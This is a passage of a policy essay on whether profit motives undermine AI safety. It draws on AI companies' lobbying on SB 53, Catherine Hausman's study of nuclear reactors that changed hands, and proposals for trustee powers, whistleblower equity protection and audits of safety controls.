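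Company support for laws is harder to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, after lobbying against it the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might be partly meant to prevent a catastrophe, but could also hinder competitors and reassure regulators after the Hugging Face intrusion.

A compliance cost that is the same for every developer can give large companies an advantage over smaller competitors. If complying with a law cost each developer $50 million a year, a company with $80 billion in revenue would spend about 0.06 percent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. The large company could support the law purely out of self-interest, provided that the law never stopped its own work. This explanation doesn't fit every case. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from its heaviest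 duties, and Elon Musk supported SB 1047 when his company xAI was still trying to catch up with OpenAI.

A company might support a law because it fears a disaster, wants to repair its reputation, hopes to burden its rivals, or prefers one federal rule to many state ones. Its public statements can be the same in each case. These motives lead to different behaviour only when a rule binds the company and is expensive to obey, which has rarely happened.

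In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model in breach of its own safety plan. The group argued that if the plan's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The allegation does not establish a violation, but it concerns the kind of decision that a company's general support for regulation cannot predict.

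Anthropic faced another such choice over its pledge to pause, which it dropped in February 2026 after competition had made it expensive to keep. But both companies stopped some profitable work after the summer's intrusions, and Anthropic risked far more than a $200 million contract in its dispute with the Pentagon. Both will clearly accept some losses on terms they choose themselves, but there is much less evidence that they would do so on terms set by somebody else.

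The evidence also cannot separate executives' desire for money from their desire to win. Sam Altman owned no shares in OpenAI at the time of its 2025 restructuring, yet the company had competed as hard as any other. A chief executive may want to build the most powerful AI for its own sake, or may believe that a rival would build it less safely, and taking away their stock would not change either motive.

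### Reactors under profit-seeking owners

American nuclear power is a better test of how profit affects safety, because many reactors changed owners while the technology and the safety regulator stayed the same. Regulators had previously set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs. From 1999, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, many utilities sold or transferred reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. An extra day of operation was worth much more to these companies, and some people feared that they would neglect maintenance to keep the reactors running.

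In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman tested whether they did. About half of the country's reactors had changed hands in this way, 48 out of 103 by 2007. She compared the change in each group's safety record, a method called difference in differences. Here is an invented example. If the reactors that changed hands went from 100 unplanned shutdowns a year to 60, and the others went from 100 to 75, the estimated effect of the new owners is:

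(60 − 100) − (75 − 100) = −15

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a drop of 40 shutdowns to the new owners, but 25 of those shutdowns would probably have been avoided anyway. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

Hausman looked at unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse under the new owners, and on some measures it improved. The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so good maintenance helped both profits and safety. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors under the new owners produced about 10 percent more electricity, mostly because they spent less time shut down.

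The study is strong evidence that profit does not always make a dangerous business more dangerous. But it measures frequent, small failures, because no American reactor melted down during those years. An owner may have good reason to prevent a shutdown that costs $1 million a day and still neglect the risk of a disaster whose costs would fall mostly on the public, as the owner of Davis-Besse did.

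The NRC also had inspectors at every reactor, whoever owned it, and could close any of them. Hausman's result shows that profit-seeking companies can run dangerous machines safely under a strong regulator. She did not study whether they would have accepted that regulator if they had been free to refuse, as AI companies are. An AI company also earns money by releasing a more capable model before its rivals do, whereas a reactor owner gains nothing from frequently building reactors with unfamiliar designs.

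### Keeping safety decisions away from the share price

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already tried disinterested trustees as a remedy. A paper described by Fortune (2026) argues that OpenAI's directors harmed investors and defeated their own purpose when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, since he returned and the directors who cared about safety left. This is a good argument for giving overseers options other than dismissing the chief executive. If the directors had been able to delay one model for two months and publish their reasons, employees would have had much less cause to revolt. Anthropic could give its trustees that power now. Preventing anyone from dissolving the trust during such a delay would also help.

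Whistleblower protection addresses the threat in OpenAI's exit agreements. A ban on dismissing people who report dangers isn't enough when most of their pay is in shares. The law should also forbid a company to cancel their equity, exclude them from share sales or stop their shares from vesting while officials investigate a complaint. Going public has already helped Anthropic's staff a little, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. An employee could rely on that law after reporting that the company had lied to investors about its safeguards, but probably not after reporting a danger that the company had honestly disclosed.

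Congress could also require listed AI companies to have their safety controls audited. After the Enron scandal, it required managers of listed companies to assess their financial controls every year, and outside auditors to give an opinion on those controls at larger companies. Chief executives must also personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Congress could apply the same rules to the security of model weights, the isolation of test environments and the reporting of incidents. An executive with $20 billion in shares would then have to consider the risk of prison as well as the share price.

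This would be fairly easy to add to existing law, but it would not cover OpenAI while it stayed private, and it might give a company with poor controls a reason not to list. The duty should therefore depend on what a company builds, with the audit modeled on the stock market rules. Congress should also leave out the grace period in the financial rules, which lets a newly listed company skip the assessment of its controls in its first annual report.

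The most drastic idea is to keep AI companies off the stock market until Congress has passed a safety law. Once millions of people own AI shares through their pensions, a rule that lowers the share price will hurt voters, and politicians may become reluctant to pass it. The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI was a private company when its employees and investors brought Altman back, and private owners can lobby as well as public shareholders can. Listing also forces a company to disclose its finances, its contracts and who controls it, and outsiders could not see most of this at Anthropic before it listed. A ban that started now would come too late for Anthropic and would mainly affect OpenAI, which would have a strong financial reason to want Congress to pass a law quickly, though not necessarily a strict one.
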